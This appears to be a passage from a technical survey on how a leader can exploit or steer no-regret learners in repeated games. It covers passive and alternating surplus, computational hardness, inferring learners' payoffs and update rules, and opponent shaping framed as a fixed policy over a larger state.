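$$y_i(t) = \frac{e^{-\eta \delta_i t}}{\sum_j e^{-\eta \delta_j t}}.$$

The leader's surplus in that round is $\sum_i \delta_i\, y_i(t)$, which is $-1/\eta$ times the rate of change of $\ln \sum_j e^{-\eta\delta_j t}$. Treating time as continuous and adding up over the whole game gives

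$$\frac{1}{\eta}\Big[\ln m - \ln \sum_j e^{-\eta \delta_j T}\Big] \;\longrightarrow\; \frac{\ln(m/k)}{\eta}.$$

With separate rounds, the leader gets slightly more. If several mixtures secure $V$, the leader should choose one that leaves the learner the fewest best replies.

In a version of rock-paper-scissors, the learner can also forfeit, which gives the leader a point whatever the leader plays. If the leader plays each move a third of the time, the learner averages zero with any of the three real moves and loses a point by forfeiting. A learner using multiplicative weights forfeits a quarter of the time at first. With a step size of 0.01, it loses about 29 points in total, nearly all of them in the first 500 rounds. With half the step size, it would learn half as fast and lose twice as many points.

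Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis call this passive surplus and show that it is of order $N_{\text{sub}}/\eta$ for the whole family, where $N_{\text{sub}}$ is the number of inferior replies. The penalty $h$ affects how the surplus is spread over the rounds. A learner with a quadratic penalty and a step size of 0.01 would stop forfeiting completely after about 33 rounds, whereas multiplicative weights never brings the probability of an inferior reply to zero.

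In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, no move is worse than another against an even mixture. A leader who plays that mixture has an expected payoff of exactly zero per round however the learner moves, so a fixed strategy that secures the game's value earns nothing above it.

### What alternating collects

In any zero-sum game, the leader could not gain by varying its play against a multiplicative-weights learner that adjusted continuously. Assos and colleagues prove that the leader's total payoff would depend only on how much each of the learner's actions would have earned in total by the end. Those totals depend only on how often the leader took each action, so some constant mixture would do as well as any sequence. But a real learner adjusts only between rounds, and the leader can exploit the lag.

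In rock-paper-scissors, the leader can simply cycle through the three moves. The table shows one cycle with a step size of 0.01.

| Leader plays | Learner's chance of rock, paper, scissors | Leader's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 0 |
| Paper | 0.333, 0.337, 0.330 | 0.0033 |
| Scissors | 0.330, 0.337, 0.333 | 0.0067 |

After rock, the learner leans towards paper and away from scissors, so the leader is slightly less likely to lose by playing paper. After paper, the learner is more likely to play paper than rock, so scissors wins more often than it loses. After all three moves, the learner's totals are level again and the leader has earned about $\eta$. Over $T$ rounds, the leader earns about $\eta T/3$, or 33 points in 10,000 rounds.

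This is active surplus. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis construct it more generally by splitting a mixture $x^*$ that secures the value into two mixtures, $x'$ and $x''$, whose average is $x^*$. The leader plays them in turn. If $v'_i$ is what $x'$ earns against reply $i$, each pair of rounds earns the leader at least

$$2V + \sum_i v'_i\,\big[y_i(\text{before}) - y_i(\text{after})\big],$$

where "before" and "after" refer to the learner's response to $x'$. The learner moves away from replies with a high $v'_i$, which did badly against $x'$, so the sum is positive, and its size is about $\eta$ times the variance of $v'$. The leader needs two best replies to $x^*$ that fare differently against some action in the mixture, or there would be no preference to flip back and forth.

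Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis show that large random zero-sum games usually meet this condition. With ten actions each and payoffs drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, their bound puts the probability at about 99 per cent. But the surplus they can guarantee for games of that size is less than a trillionth of $\eta T$, so the theorem shows how the surplus grows without usefully estimating its size.

For multiplicative weights with payoffs between −1 and 1, Assos and colleagues show that choosing each round's action separately can add at most $\eta T/2$. The penalty taker who alternates sides without randomising gains $(T/2)\tanh\eta$, which is close to that bound when $\eta$ is small. A near-optimal sequence is hard to compute in general-sum games, but Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis find in *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* that pure actions are enough to collect the surplus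 at both rates in zero-sum games, apart from rounding losses.

No choice of step size lets a learner suppress both kinds of surplus. Suppose the leader cycles for a million rounds against the learner who can forfeit. With a step size of 0.1, the learner loses about 3 points by forfeiting and about 33,000 to the cycle. With 0.00001, it loses about 29,000 by forfeiting and about 3 to the cycle. With 0.001, which is $1/\sqrt{T}$ for $T$ rounds, it loses about 290 by forfeiting and about 330 to the cycle. When the step size is set to $1/\sqrt{T}$, both losses grow like $\sqrt{T}$.

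### Noise and shrinking steps

These results assume that the learner knows its totals exactly and keeps its step size constant. In *Noise Shapes the Surplus*, Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis drop both assumptions. Their learner adds random errors to its totals and uses a step size $\eta_t$ that shrinks in proportion to $t^{-\rho}$, for some $\rho$ between 0 and 1. The leader knows the update rule but never sees the errors, and sets its timetable in advance.

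Shrinking steps nearly eliminate passive surplus. The learner starts with large steps and abandons bad replies early, so those replies are far behind by the time its steps are small. In the forfeiting game without noise, a learner with $\eta_t = 1/\sqrt{t+1}$ gives up about 0.9 points by forfeiting, however long the game lasts. A learner with a constant step size suited to a million rounds gives up about 290.

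Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis prove that any mixture chosen without regard to the length of the game earns at most a constant surplus if two probabilities each have a finite sum over all rounds: the probability that the learner plays an inferior reply, and the probability of an error large enough to hide the difference between replies. Both sums are finite for the entropy and quadratic penalties when the errors average zero and have finite variance. With a third family, the Tsallis penalties, the probability of inferior replies falls more slowly, and the upper bound on this surplus can grow with the length of the game if the step size shrinks too fast.

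Alternating still earns the leader a surplus, because the learner keeps reacting. The surplus is on the order of the sum of the step sizes, $\sum_t \eta_t$, which grows like $T^{1-\rho}$. In rock-paper-scissors without noise, a leader who cycles against a learner with step sizes $\eta_t = 1/\sqrt{t+1}$ collects more than 600 points over a million rounds.

The leader can also profit from the way the learner splits its play among tied replies. Suppose a goalkeeper has two ways of diving left, each of which stops any shot to the left, and one way of diving right. If the kicker chooses sides evenly, all three dives tie, and multiplicative weights gives each a third. The goalkeeper then covers the left two thirds of the time, and a shot to the right earns 1/3 on average. A kicker who always shot right would soon teach the goalkeeper to cover that side. It can instead lean right in round $t$ by

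$$\varepsilon_t = c\Big(\frac{1}{\eta_{t+1}} - \frac{1}{\eta_t}\Big),$$

with a small constant $c$. These amounts add up to $c(1/\eta_t - 1/\eta_0)$, so once multiplied by the step size, their combined effect on the goalkeeper never exceeds $c$. The surplus grows like $1/\eta_T$, or $T^\rho$. Passive play would have earned nothing here, since no dive is inferior. A kicker who knows the length of the contest could do about as well with one fixed mixture, leaning right by a constant amount proportional to $T^{\rho-1}$. The limit on fixed play does not cover mixtures tuned in this way.

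The table shows how the leader's total gain grows under the conditions described above.

| Game and learner | Leader's play | Total gain grows like | If steps are near $1/\sqrt{T}$ or $1/\sqrt{t}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top and Bottom, mean-based | Top, then Bottom | $T$ | $T$ |
| Zero-sum, constant $\eta$ | Fixed, some replies inferior | $1/\eta$ | $\sqrt{T}$ |
| Zero-sum, constant $\eta$ | Fixed, all replies tied | zero | zero |
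| Zero-sum, constant $\eta$ | Alternating | $\eta T$ | $\sqrt{T}$ |
| Zero-sum, shrinking $\eta_t$ | Fixed without regard to $T$ | at most a constant | at most a constant |
| Zero-sum, shrinking $\eta_t$ | Leaning towards a profitable side | $T^{\rho}$ | $\sqrt{T}$ |
| Zero-sum, shrinking $\eta_t$ | Alternating | $T^{1-\rho}$ | $\sqrt{T}$ |

Fresh errors in each round don't change the rates for leaning and alternating, as long as the errors average zero and have finite variance. Errors that accumulate in the totals are more disruptive. After $t$ rounds, their sum is typically about $\sqrt{t}$, and the step size scales their effect on the learner to about $t^{1/2-\rho}$. If $\rho$ is below 1/2, this effect keeps growing, and the goalkeeper almost stops reacting to single kicks. In the ordinary penalty game, the kicker's surplus from alternating then grows only like $\sqrt{T}$, and no timetable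 set in advance does better. With $\rho = 1/4$, the surplus would grow like $T^{3/4}$ without the accumulated errors. For a million kicks, $T^{3/4}$ is about 32,000, while $\sqrt{T}$ is 1,000.

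## What a shaper must know and compute

People worked out the schedules described so far by studying one game and one learner at a time. A leader in an unfamiliar game would need a general method. If the leader knows both players' payoffs, it can use linear programming to choose a commitment. A shaper who also knows the learner's update rule has to choose among sequences of play, and a game with two actions and 1,000 rounds has $2^{1000}$ of them.

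Many of these sequences have the same effect because multiplicative weights responds only to its running totals, which depend on how often the leader has taken each action, not the order. In the Top and Bottom game, a computer can treat all histories with the same numbers of Tops and Bottoms as one case and work backwards from the last round. That leaves about 500,000 cases, which is a small calculation. If the leader had 20 actions instead of two, there would be more than $10^{41}$ cases.

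### A fixed loss per round

Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman (2025) proved in *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners* that, unless P = NP, there is a constant $c > 0$ for which no algorithm with running time polynomial in $T$ can guarantee the leader a total within $cT$ of the best possible against multiplicative weights. P = NP would mean that whenever a computer can check a solution quickly, it can also find one quickly, which most computer scientists doubt.

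A shortfall of $cT$ is a fixed loss per round, so it can reduce the lasting advantage that shaping has in games like Top and Bottom, however long the game goes on. An earlier theorem about fictitious play, by Assos, Dagan and Daskalakis, had ruled out only guarantees that the shortfall stays within a constant number of points, and a shortfall that small hardly matters in a long game.

The 2025 proof starts from a travelling salesman problem in which every road has length 1 or 2. It turns the map into a game where the leader does best by following a short tour, playing each road for a long block of rounds. The proof rules out a fast method that always earns more than about 99.9 per cent of the best total, but it leaves open whether one could always earn 99 per cent.

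### Activate, then harvest

In *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis extend the result to every deterministic mean-based learner whose margin $\gamma T$ grows slowly enough. They start from a different NP-hard problem, finding a large independent set in a graph, which is a set of vertices no two of which share an edge.

Take a graph with three vertices in a row, A–B–C. The leader can play Setup, or it can activate or harvest any vertex. The learner can play a vertex, an alarm attached to a vertex or an edge, or a neutral action that always earns it nothing. The leader earns a point only when it harvests a vertex while the learner is playing that same vertex. Its moves change the learner's totals as follows:

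- Setup takes 1/3 from every vertex and 1/2 from every alarm.
- Activating a vertex adds 1 to that vertex, to its own alarm and to the alarm on each of its edges.
- Harvesting a vertex takes 1 from that vertex and leaves the alarms alone.

| After | A | B | C | Alarm AB | Alarm BC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 rounds of Setup | −100 | −100 | −100 | −150 | −150 |
| 150 rounds activating A | 50 | −100 | −100 | 0 | −150 |
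| 50 rounds harvesting A | 0 | −100 | −100 | 0 | −150 |
| 150 rounds activating C | 0 | −100 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 rounds harvesting C | 0 | −100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A learner that plays the highest total chooses A while the leader harvests A, and C while the leader harvests C, so the leader collects about 50 points from each. If the leader had activated B after A, the alarm on the edge between A and B would have reached 150 and B only 50, so the learner would have played the alarm and the leader would have earned nothing. Activating A for longer would not have helped, because A's own alarm rises just as fast and would still end the harvest after 50 rounds.

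The leader therefore earns about 50 points for each vertex in an independent set. It remains to show that no mixture of activating and harvesting does much better without revealing a large independent set. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis extract one from the leader's action counts alone. Let the setup level $L$ be the number of Setup rounds divided by the number of vertices. They select a vertex if the leader has activated it at least $0.9L$ times and none of its neighbours more than $0.6L$ times. Over any stretch in which the level rises by less than half, they cannot select two neighbours. If they select A at level $L$, its count is at least $0.9L$ and cannot fall. To select its neighbour B later in the stretch, they would need A's count to be below $0.6 \times 1.5L = 0.9L$. The largest set they find this way limits the leader's earnings.

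It is NP-hard even to tell graphs with a large independent set from graphs whose largest such set is 128 times smaller. Together with the bounds in the proof, this means no fast method can always earn even 30 per cent of the best total. Commitment is no substitute in these games, because the best commitment on a graph with $N$ vertices earns only $1/(2N+4)$ per round, while the best schedule can earn an amount per round that does not shrink as the graph grows.

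### What hardness leaves open

These theorems concern the worst case. The hard games are artificial, and they grow with the horizon. In this last proof, a graph of 100 vertices becomes a game of more than 600 million rounds. The proof relies on exact payoffs, and Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis leave open whether small random changes to the payoffs would make good planning easy.

A leader also does not need a near-optimal plan to gain from shaping. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli, 2023) gives a linear program for the most that a leader could earn against any no-regret learner. It searches over long-run patterns of joint play that leave the learner without external regret. In the Top and Bottom game this bound is about 1.05 points per round, so the simple schedule that earned 0.9 cannot be far from the best. A leader cannot always reach the bound.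 In one of the paper's games the bound is 2, but a leader can earn only 1 against a mean-based learner, because reaching 2 requires the learner to often play an action that is never a best response.

*On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* (2026) studies a learner that best-responds to the leader's past play, and shows that the results of shaping depend heavily on the game. In one example, the leader gains an amount proportional to $T$ just by alternating between two actions. In another, nothing the leader does changes the learner's reply. In a third, one action never gives the leader any immediate payoff, yet every near-optimal plan uses it. In some games, no short cycle of actions is optimal.

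In zero-sum games, the leader hardly needs to plan. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis show that it can take the action with the highest payoff against the learner's current mixture. This secures at least the value of the game in every round, and no sequence of actions can beat that value by more than the learner's regret. The same short-sighted rule would do badly in the Top and Bottom game, where Bottom never gives the leader less than Top in the current round. Against multiplicative weights, the leader would always play Bottom and would lose nearly 2 points per round once the learner settled on Mid. Efficient methods also exist for many auctions and contracts, and for learners with a short memory.

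### Unknown payoffs

Even the linear programs for commitment require the learner's payoffs. A leader who knows only its own payoffs could run a no-swap-regret algorithm instead. But Brown and colleagues prove that in almost every game without an equilibrium in pure actions, if both players run such algorithms, at least one would make a lasting gain by switching to its best commitment. Knowing the other player's payoffs therefore often lets a player earn more per round.

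The leader can try to infer the learner's payoffs from its moves, but low regret alone does not make those moves informative. Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar (2025), in *Learning to Steer Learners in Games*, construct two games that differ only in the learner's payoffs. For any method the leader uses, there is a no-regret learner that keeps the leader below the Stackelberg value by a fixed amount per round in one of the two games. For example, if the leader spends 1,000 rounds of a million-round game testing a learner that tolerates a total regret of 4,000, the learner can play misleading moves throughout the test, provided it loses no more than 4 points on each. The leader does better if it knows something about the update rule, such as that the learner climbs its gradient with known step sizes. It can then estimate the payoffs in a share of the rounds that shrinks toward zero as the game gets longer,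 and commit with a safety margin, much like the tilt in Deng and colleagues' proof.

How long the estimation takes depends on how the learner remembers. Brown and colleagues construct a game in which the leader has $M$ actions. For each action $j$, the learner has a matching reply that pays the leader $j/M$ and an alternative that pays the leader nothing. The learner earns 1 from one of these replies and nothing from the other, but the leader does not know which. The leader wants the highest-numbered action for which the learner prefers the matching reply. The learner can also hedge between any two of the leader's actions with a safe reply that earns it 2/3 against either.

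Suppose the leader has played action $i$ for $n_i$ rounds and now tests action $j$. After $n_j$ rounds of $j$, the learner's preferred reply to $j$ has a total of $n_j$, and the safe reply has $\tfrac{2}{3}(n_i + n_j)$. A learner that picks the reply with the highest total keeps playing the safe one until $n_j$ exceeds $2n_i$, so each test must last twice as long as the one before. If the first test takes 100 rounds, testing 20 actions takes about 105 million. The proof uses a factor of 3/2 to allow for some slack, and the number of rounds is still exponential in $M$.

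A learner without swap regret cannot hedge for so long. Each time it plays the safe reply against $j$, it loses 1/3 of a point compared with its preferred reply, and this loss adds to the regret for the safe reply specifically. The leader can play each action in turn until it has seen one of the two informative replies often enough. The total number of rounds is at most on the order of $M^3$ times the learner's regret bound. Learners with low regret over every stretch of the game, such as online gradient descent, also reveal their preferences in polynomial time if none of the relevant replies is too rare to find.

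The long memory that lets a leader exploit a mean-based learner thus also makes the learner slow to show how it would respond to something new. This slowness protects the learner only in part. A leader with only three replies to distinguish can tolerate a few doublings, and some exploitation needs little information. Braverman and colleagues' seller, for example, can use the same timetable for any distribution of the buyer's values. A learner without swap regret responds quickly, but the leader can then earn no more than the Stackelberg value from it.

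### Searching nearby

A leader facing a mean-based learner can settle for a less ambitious target, a commitment that no small change would improve by much. *Learning Local Stackelberg Equilibria from Repeated Interactions with a Learning Agent* gives an algorithm for finding one. The learner responds to the leader's average past play, which becomes harder to move as the game goes on. If the leader has played Top in half the rounds so far, raising the share to three quarters means playing Top for as many rounds again as the whole game has lasted. Small changes take fewer rounds, so the algorithm adjusts the average gradually.

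As long as the learner's reply stays the same, the leader moves the average in whichever direction raises its own payoff. When the reply changes, the average has crossed a boundary. The leader backtracks to locate the boundary, then searches along it for other replies that might give it a higher payoff. This search is important because some regions are so thin that random probing would almost never hit them.

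For a fixed accuracy, the number of rounds is polynomial in the size of the game, provided the learner's payoffs are not too finely balanced. It is exponential in the inverse of the accuracy, which is unavoidable against fictitious play. The proof uses a chain of small regions, each with a higher payoff for the leader than the last. A leader who starts knowing nothing has to follow the chain, and each step multiplies the length of the history.

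A local optimum may also be poor. In the game where an even mix of Top and Bottom was worth 3.5 to the leader, always playing Top is a local optimum worth 2. Playing Top slightly less often lowers the leader's payoff, because the learner doesn't switch to Right until the leader cuts Top to half. In Stackelberg security games, such as the patrol problems, however, local and global optima give the leader the same payoff.

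Payments can measure preferences more directly, because a mediator can find the smallest payment that changes a player's choice. In *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games*, the mediator sees only how each round ends, and needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ observations to learn payoff differences to within $\varepsilon$. Its average payment while learning and steering over $T$ rounds shrinks like $T^{-1/8}$, so cutting that average tenfold requires 100 million times as many rounds.

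### Unknown update rules

A leader needs to know the learner's payoffs but not its algorithm to secure the Stackelberg value, while a shaper usually needs to know both. For example, playing Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500 works against a learner that chooses actions by their cumulative payoffs, but the shaper loses about 1 point per round with the same schedule against a gradient learner with a step size of 0.1.

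After 500 rounds of Top, the two learners look the same, since both play Left every time. A leader who is unsure which one it faces can switch to Bottom and return to Top the first time it sees Mid, which only the gradient learner plays at that stage. It still earns about 900 points from the learner that goes by totals, and it loses fewer than 20 on average to the gradient learner instead of nearly 1,000. However, it can no longer set its timetable in advance, because the return to Top depends on what the learner plays.

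Huang, Thoma and colleagues (2024) study this problem for a mediator who pays the players in *Learning to Steer Markovian Agents under Model Uncertainty*. Their agents are Markovian, meaning that an agent's next policy depends only on its current policy and the rewards on offer, including payments. If the mediator knows the update rule, it can choose the next payment from the agents' current policies alone. If it doesn't, it also needs to consider how they responded to earlier payments. Suppose two hunters currently choose stag 40 per cent of the time. If a small payment quickly raised this from 30 per cent, another small payment should be enough. If the payment barely changed their behaviour, the mediator should offer more.

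The mediator has a list of possible update rules and can practise on simulations of each, but it gets only one run with the real agents. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with the length of the run, so Huang and colleagues replace the history with a belief, which is the probability of each rule given what the agents have done. In their stag hunt, the agents' learning rate varies randomly from step to step around an average of either 0.7 or 1.0, with a standard deviation of 0.3. If the two averages start out equally likely and the mediator observes a rate of 1.2, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the higher average to 76 per cent. After ten steps, the odds in favour of the true average are typically about 150 to 1.

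Huang and colleagues compared a strategy that uses this belief with two that each assume one of the averages. Success means the agents finish within a small tolerance of the best outcome after 500 steps.

| True average rate | Mediator's strategy | Success | Total payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Assumes 0.7 | 99% | 10.6 |
| 0.7 | Assumes 1.0 | 13% | 7.6 |
| 0.7 | Uses belief | 87% | 10.5 |
| 1.0 | Assumes 0.7 | 100% | 8.2 |
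| 1.0 | Assumes 1.0 | 100% | 5.6 |
| 1.0 | Uses belief | 99% | 6.1 |

The plan fails if the mediator overestimates how fast the agents learn, whereas underestimating their speed only wastes money. The belief-based strategy avoids most of this waste but fails more often with slow learners than the cautious strategy does. If both averages are equally likely, the belief-based strategy costs 8.3 on average and succeeds 93 per cent of the time, compared with 9.4 and 99.5 per cent for the cautious one. A mediator who cares mainly about the outcome might therefore do better to assume the agents are slow and overpay.

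With many possible rules, tracking a belief over them becomes impractical. In another experiment, ten agents each belonged to one of three types, which makes 59,049 combinations. Agents of two of the types slowed their learning when payments rose above a threshold, to collect more money along the way. Below the threshold they behaved exactly like the others, so small payments could not be used to distinguish them. Huang and colleagues trained the mediator to choose payments that would tell the types apart. It identified them with nearly 100 per cent accuracy after 30 steps, whereas random payments took more than 300. It then treated its best guess as the truth for the remaining 470 steps, and steered the agents about as well as a mediator that had known their types from the start.

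## Shaping as a fixed policy over a larger state

If Huang and colleagues' mediator sets payments based on the agents' current policies, the payments change from step to step, but the rule for setting them stays the same. Schipper's flooding cycle can also be written as one rule, because the leader can choose each output from its previous one alone (108 after 42, 70 after 108, and so on). Although this rule steers the learner, it counts as a fixed policy because it never changes and depends only on the previous round. Perhaps all dynamic shaping is therefore fixed commitment described differently.

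### The argument

The general case for this view has three premises.

1. The learner's next move and its next update depend only on its current state and on what the leader does.
2. If the leader counts the learner's state as part of the state of the game, it faces an ordinary decision process with no other player in it.
3. Such a process has an optimal policy that does not change over time.

It follows that every optimal shaper is a fixed policy, or at least that a fixed policy could replace it at no loss.

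The decision process is a Markov decision process, in which a single agent observes a state at each step and chooses an action, and these determine its reward and the probabilities of the next state. Garrido-Merchán gives a two-state example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The opponent plays tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, so the state is the move it is about to play. If each round counts for 60 per cent as much as the one before, the best policy is to defect when tit-for-tat is about to cooperate and to cooperate when it is about to defect. The player's moves then alternate forever, although the policy never changes. This policy is worth 7.81 points, compared with 7.5 for always cooperating and 6.5 for always defecting.

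Tit-for-tat doesn't learn, but the same method works on some opponents that do. *Strategizing against Q-learners* (Arslantas, Yuceel and Sayin, 2024) studies a learner that keeps an estimate of each action's payoff. After playing an action, it moves that estimate part of the way towards the payoff it received, and it plays actions with higher estimates more often. However long the history of play, the learner's behaviour depends only on its current estimates. A strategic player who knows the algorithm and sees every move can calculate these estimates too. The paper shows that a single strategic player facing such learners faces a Markov decision process, and that a policy that depends only on the estimates is optimal.

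### The meta-game

*Model-Free Opponent Shaping* applies the idea to learners that update between episodes. One step of its meta-game is a whole episode of the original game.

| Component | In the meta-game | In the repeated prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| State | The policies both players used in the last episode | Each player's probability of cooperating at the start and after CC, CD, DC and DD, ten numbers in all |
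| Action | The leader's policy for the next episode | Five probabilities |
| Observation | Whatever the leader can see of the state | All ten numbers |
| Transition | The learner's update between episodes | One gradient step |
| Reward | The leader's return from the episode | Its discounted payoff over the repeated game |

Write $\phi_t$ for the leader's policy in episode $t$, $\psi_t$ for the learner's, and $f$ for the learner's update rule. The leader looks for a meta-policy $\mu$, a rule for choosing policies, that maximises its total return when

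$$\phi_{t+1} \sim \mu(\cdot \mid \phi_t, \psi_t), \qquad \psi_{t+1} = f(\phi_t, \psi_t).$$

A neural network implements $\mu$, and its output still changes after training even though its weights are fixed. Against a naive learner in the prisoner's dilemma, the trained network plays tit-for-tat until the learner cooperates often enough, then alternates between an extortion-like policy and defection.

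The part that stays fixed can also be an update rule. In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (2026), the leader's policy changes over a "lifetime", a sequence of matches in which no agent's parameters reset. A separate network supplies the update rule, and training adjusts that network to maximise the leader's return over the lifetime.

### Top and Bottom as one rule

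In Deng and colleagues' game, the leader could follow a single fixed rule and still play Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500. Let Mid's deficit be the number of points by which its total trails Right's. The leader plays Top as long as the deficit is smaller than the number of rounds left, and otherwise plays Bottom.

| After round | Mid's deficit | Rounds left | Leader's next move |
|---|---|---|---|
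| 100 | 100 | 900 | Top |
| 500 | 500 | 500 | Bottom |
| 700 | 300 | 300 | Bottom |

Each round of Top raises the deficit by one and lowers the number of rounds left by one, so the two are equal after round 500. Each round of Bottom then lowers both by one, so they stay equal until they reach zero. The leader switches from Top to Bottom as soon as the deficit is large enough to last for the rest of the game.

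This rule produces the timetable when the learner starts from zero. Suppose instead that an earlier partner has put Mid 200 points behind Left and Right, which are level. The rule then switches after 400 rounds, when Mid's deficit is 600 and 600 rounds remain. Left stays ahead for another 40 rounds, and the leader then earns 2 points in each of the last 560, or 1,120 in total. With the original timetable, the leader would still earn only 900.

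### Testing the premises

The first premise holds only if the description of the learner's state is complete, and the learner's current policy may not be enough. Cooijmans, Aghajohari and Courville (2023), in *Meta-Value Learning*, mention learners with momentum, which carry part of each update over to the next. Suppose two such learners in the battle of the sexes both play Opera with probability 0.5, but one has no momentum and the other has a momentum of 1 towards Opera. Both keep 90 per cent of their momentum at each update and have a step size of 0.1. The leader plays Football, which gives both learners a gradient of −2. After one update, the first learner's probability of playing Opera drops to 0.30 and the second's to $0.5 + 0.1 \times (0.9 - 2) = 0.39$. To predict these updates, the leader has to include momentum in the state.

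A leader who keeps adding to the state in this way may end up including the entire history of play. Garrido-Merchán points out that any repeated game whose players see each other's moves becomes a game with states if each history counts as a state, and calls this a tautology. Treating each history as a state makes the first premise true but the conclusion uninformative, because any behaviour is a fixed function of the history. The argument is informative only when the learner's state is much smaller than its history, as it is for a learner that bases its choices on totals.

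The other players' learning algorithms also have to stay the same for shaping to become a single-agent problem, a condition Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) state in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*.

The second premise assumes that the leader can see the learner's state. If it can't, it can track a belief about that state instead, as Huang and colleagues' mediator does with update rules. Garrido-Merchán restates a 1965 theorem that the leader needs only this belief. Suppose the leader doesn't know whether it faces a gradient learner or one that goes by totals, and it tries Bottom after 500 rounds of Top. If the two were equally likely at first, four replies of Left lower the probability of a gradient learner to about a third, while a single reply of Mid raises it to one, so the leader returns to Top. Such responsive shaping is therefore also a fixed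 rule, but the state now includes the leader's uncertainty.

More of the state is hidden from the leader when the learner trains on batches. Meulemans and colleagues consider learners that play many episodes in parallel and then make one update based on all of them. The full state includes every parallel game as well as the learner's parameters, so a leader that acts separately in each episode sees only part of what determines the next update.

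The third premise is safest for a process with finitely many states, bounded rewards and a discount on future rewards. Garrido-Merchán explains that such a process has an optimal fixed policy that doesn't need to randomise. In the earlier game where committing to an even mix was worth 3.5, a leader facing a learner that chooses by totals doesn't need to randomise either. The leader plays Bottom until Right leads Left by two points, then Top whenever the lead is two and Bottom whenever it is one. Right stays ahead, so the leader earns 4 and 3 in turn.

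If the game has a known end, the state must include the time remaining. *On Lower Bounds for Regret in Reinforcement Learning* (2016) treats a process with a fixed horizon as an ordinary one in which each state combines an original state with a time step. According to *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017), an agent without a clock can't distinguish states that differ only in the time remaining. In the Top and Bottom game, Mid's deficit is 300 after both round 300 and round 700, but the leader should play Top the first time and Bottom the second. The network that *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* trains on matrix games has no clock, so it can't treat the last of a run's 100 episodes differently, even though nothing the learner picks up then will matter to the leader.

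However, including the date in the state makes the argument too broad, because any timetable then counts as a fixed policy. For example, "play Top in rounds 1 to 500 and Bottom in rounds 501 to 1,000" is a fixed function of the date.

If the game has no end, the learner's state may grow without limit. Arslantas and colleagues avoid this by using a learner whose estimates are weighted averages of payoffs, which stay bounded. They also discount future payoffs. A learner that keeps totals has no such bound, and a leader that repeats a manoeuvre in ever longer cycles will push the totals further and further apart.

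With infinitely many states and no discounting, the best policy may have to change even when the state does not. For example, an agent on a ladder might earn $1 - 1/n$ for each round it stays on rung $n$, and nothing for the round it takes to climb to the next rung. A rule that assigns one action to each rung either climbs forever and averages zero, or stops at some rung and averages less than 1. An agent that spends $n$ rounds on rung $n$ before climbing averages 1 in the long run, but it has to count the rounds. Mayr and Munday (2022), in *Strategy Complexity of Point Payoff, Mean Payoff and Total Payoff Objectives*, cite a counterexample by Ross in which no memoryless rule, even a randomised one, comes close to the best average. They also study an agent that wants to maximise the probability that its long-run average is not negative. With infinitely many states, this agent may need to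 track both the number of steps and its total reward so far even to come close to the optimum, but with finitely many states it needs to track neither.

### What the policies depend on

Where these conditions hold, the reduction is correct, and it is useful because a leader can search for shaping policies with standard reinforcement learning. But it shows only that a shaper's policy is fixed relative to some state. Learning algorithms are fixed in the same sense, and they still learn. Multiplicative weights, for example, always applies the same function from running totals to probabilities, and Cooijmans and colleagues describe naive learning itself as a meta-policy.

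The two kinds of leader still differ in what their policies depend on. A leader who commits to a policy responds the same way to the same recent moves at every stage of the learner's training, while a shaper may respond differently to those moves if the learner's state has changed. For a learner with a very short memory, such as Schipper's firm, recent moves reveal the whole state, so the difference disappears. For a learner that relies on running totals, the last few moves reveal very little of the state. Dependence on the learner's state could therefore serve as a test for shaping.

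*Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (Khan, Willi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of memory. "History" is what has happened so far in the current episode, and "context" is what has happened across episodes, while the learner was updating. An agent can play tit-for-tat with history alone, but it needs context to notice that a learner has become more cooperative over the last ten episodes.

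Their agent, Shaper, is a recurrent network, which carries a hidden state from one round to the next. It keeps this hidden state when an episode ends and clears it only at the end of a trial, a series of episodes with the same learner. The network's weights change only between trials. Shaper is therefore a fixed function within a trial, but its behaviour can change from episode to episode because its hidden state changes. M-FOS, the agent from *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, instead uses two networks, one to play the episode and one to choose how to play it. Meulemans and colleagues also use a single policy with a long memory, and *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) applies the distinction between history and context to language models.

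Clearing the hidden state after every episode would turn Shaper into a fixed policy in the narrower sense, since it would begin each episode the same way. Khan and colleagues tried this in matching pennies. With two-round episodes, this agent gained nothing from the learner. It did as well as the full version when episodes lasted 100 rounds, because it could work out the learner's current policy within the episode. Carrying context across episodes therefore matters when an episode is too short to reveal the learner's state.

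In another test, the learner stopped updating after two episodes of the prisoner's dilemma. Shaper adapted by switching to defection, whether or not the learner had ended up cooperative. The Good Shepherd, which has no context, could not adapt.

### A learner that responds to the whole rule

The other difference is that the learner does not best-respond to the shaper's rule as a whole, as it would have to if the rule were a Stackelberg commitment. In round 700 of the Top and Bottom game, the learner plays Right because of its totals and takes no account of how the leader chooses when to switch.

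Even if the learner knew the whole rule, it could not change when the switch happens, because Mid's deficit depends only on the leader's moves. It would play Left for the first 500 rounds and Mid for the rest, earning 550 points, and the leader would lose 1,000.

A leader facing this learner should announce a different rule. It will play Bottom throughout, as long as the learner plays Right in the first 998 rounds. The learner may play Mid in the last two. If the learner deviates earlier, the leader will switch to an even mix of Top and Bottom for the rest of the game, against which no action earns the learner more than zero on average. The learner gets 2 points if it complies and at most 1 if it doesn't, so it complies and the leader collects 1,992 points.

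The same threat doesn't work against a learner that picks the action with the highest total payoff so far. Mid has the highest total after the first round, so the learner plays it and the leader has to carry out the threat. From then on, Mid and Right each have the highest total about half the time, and the leader loses about a point per round on average.

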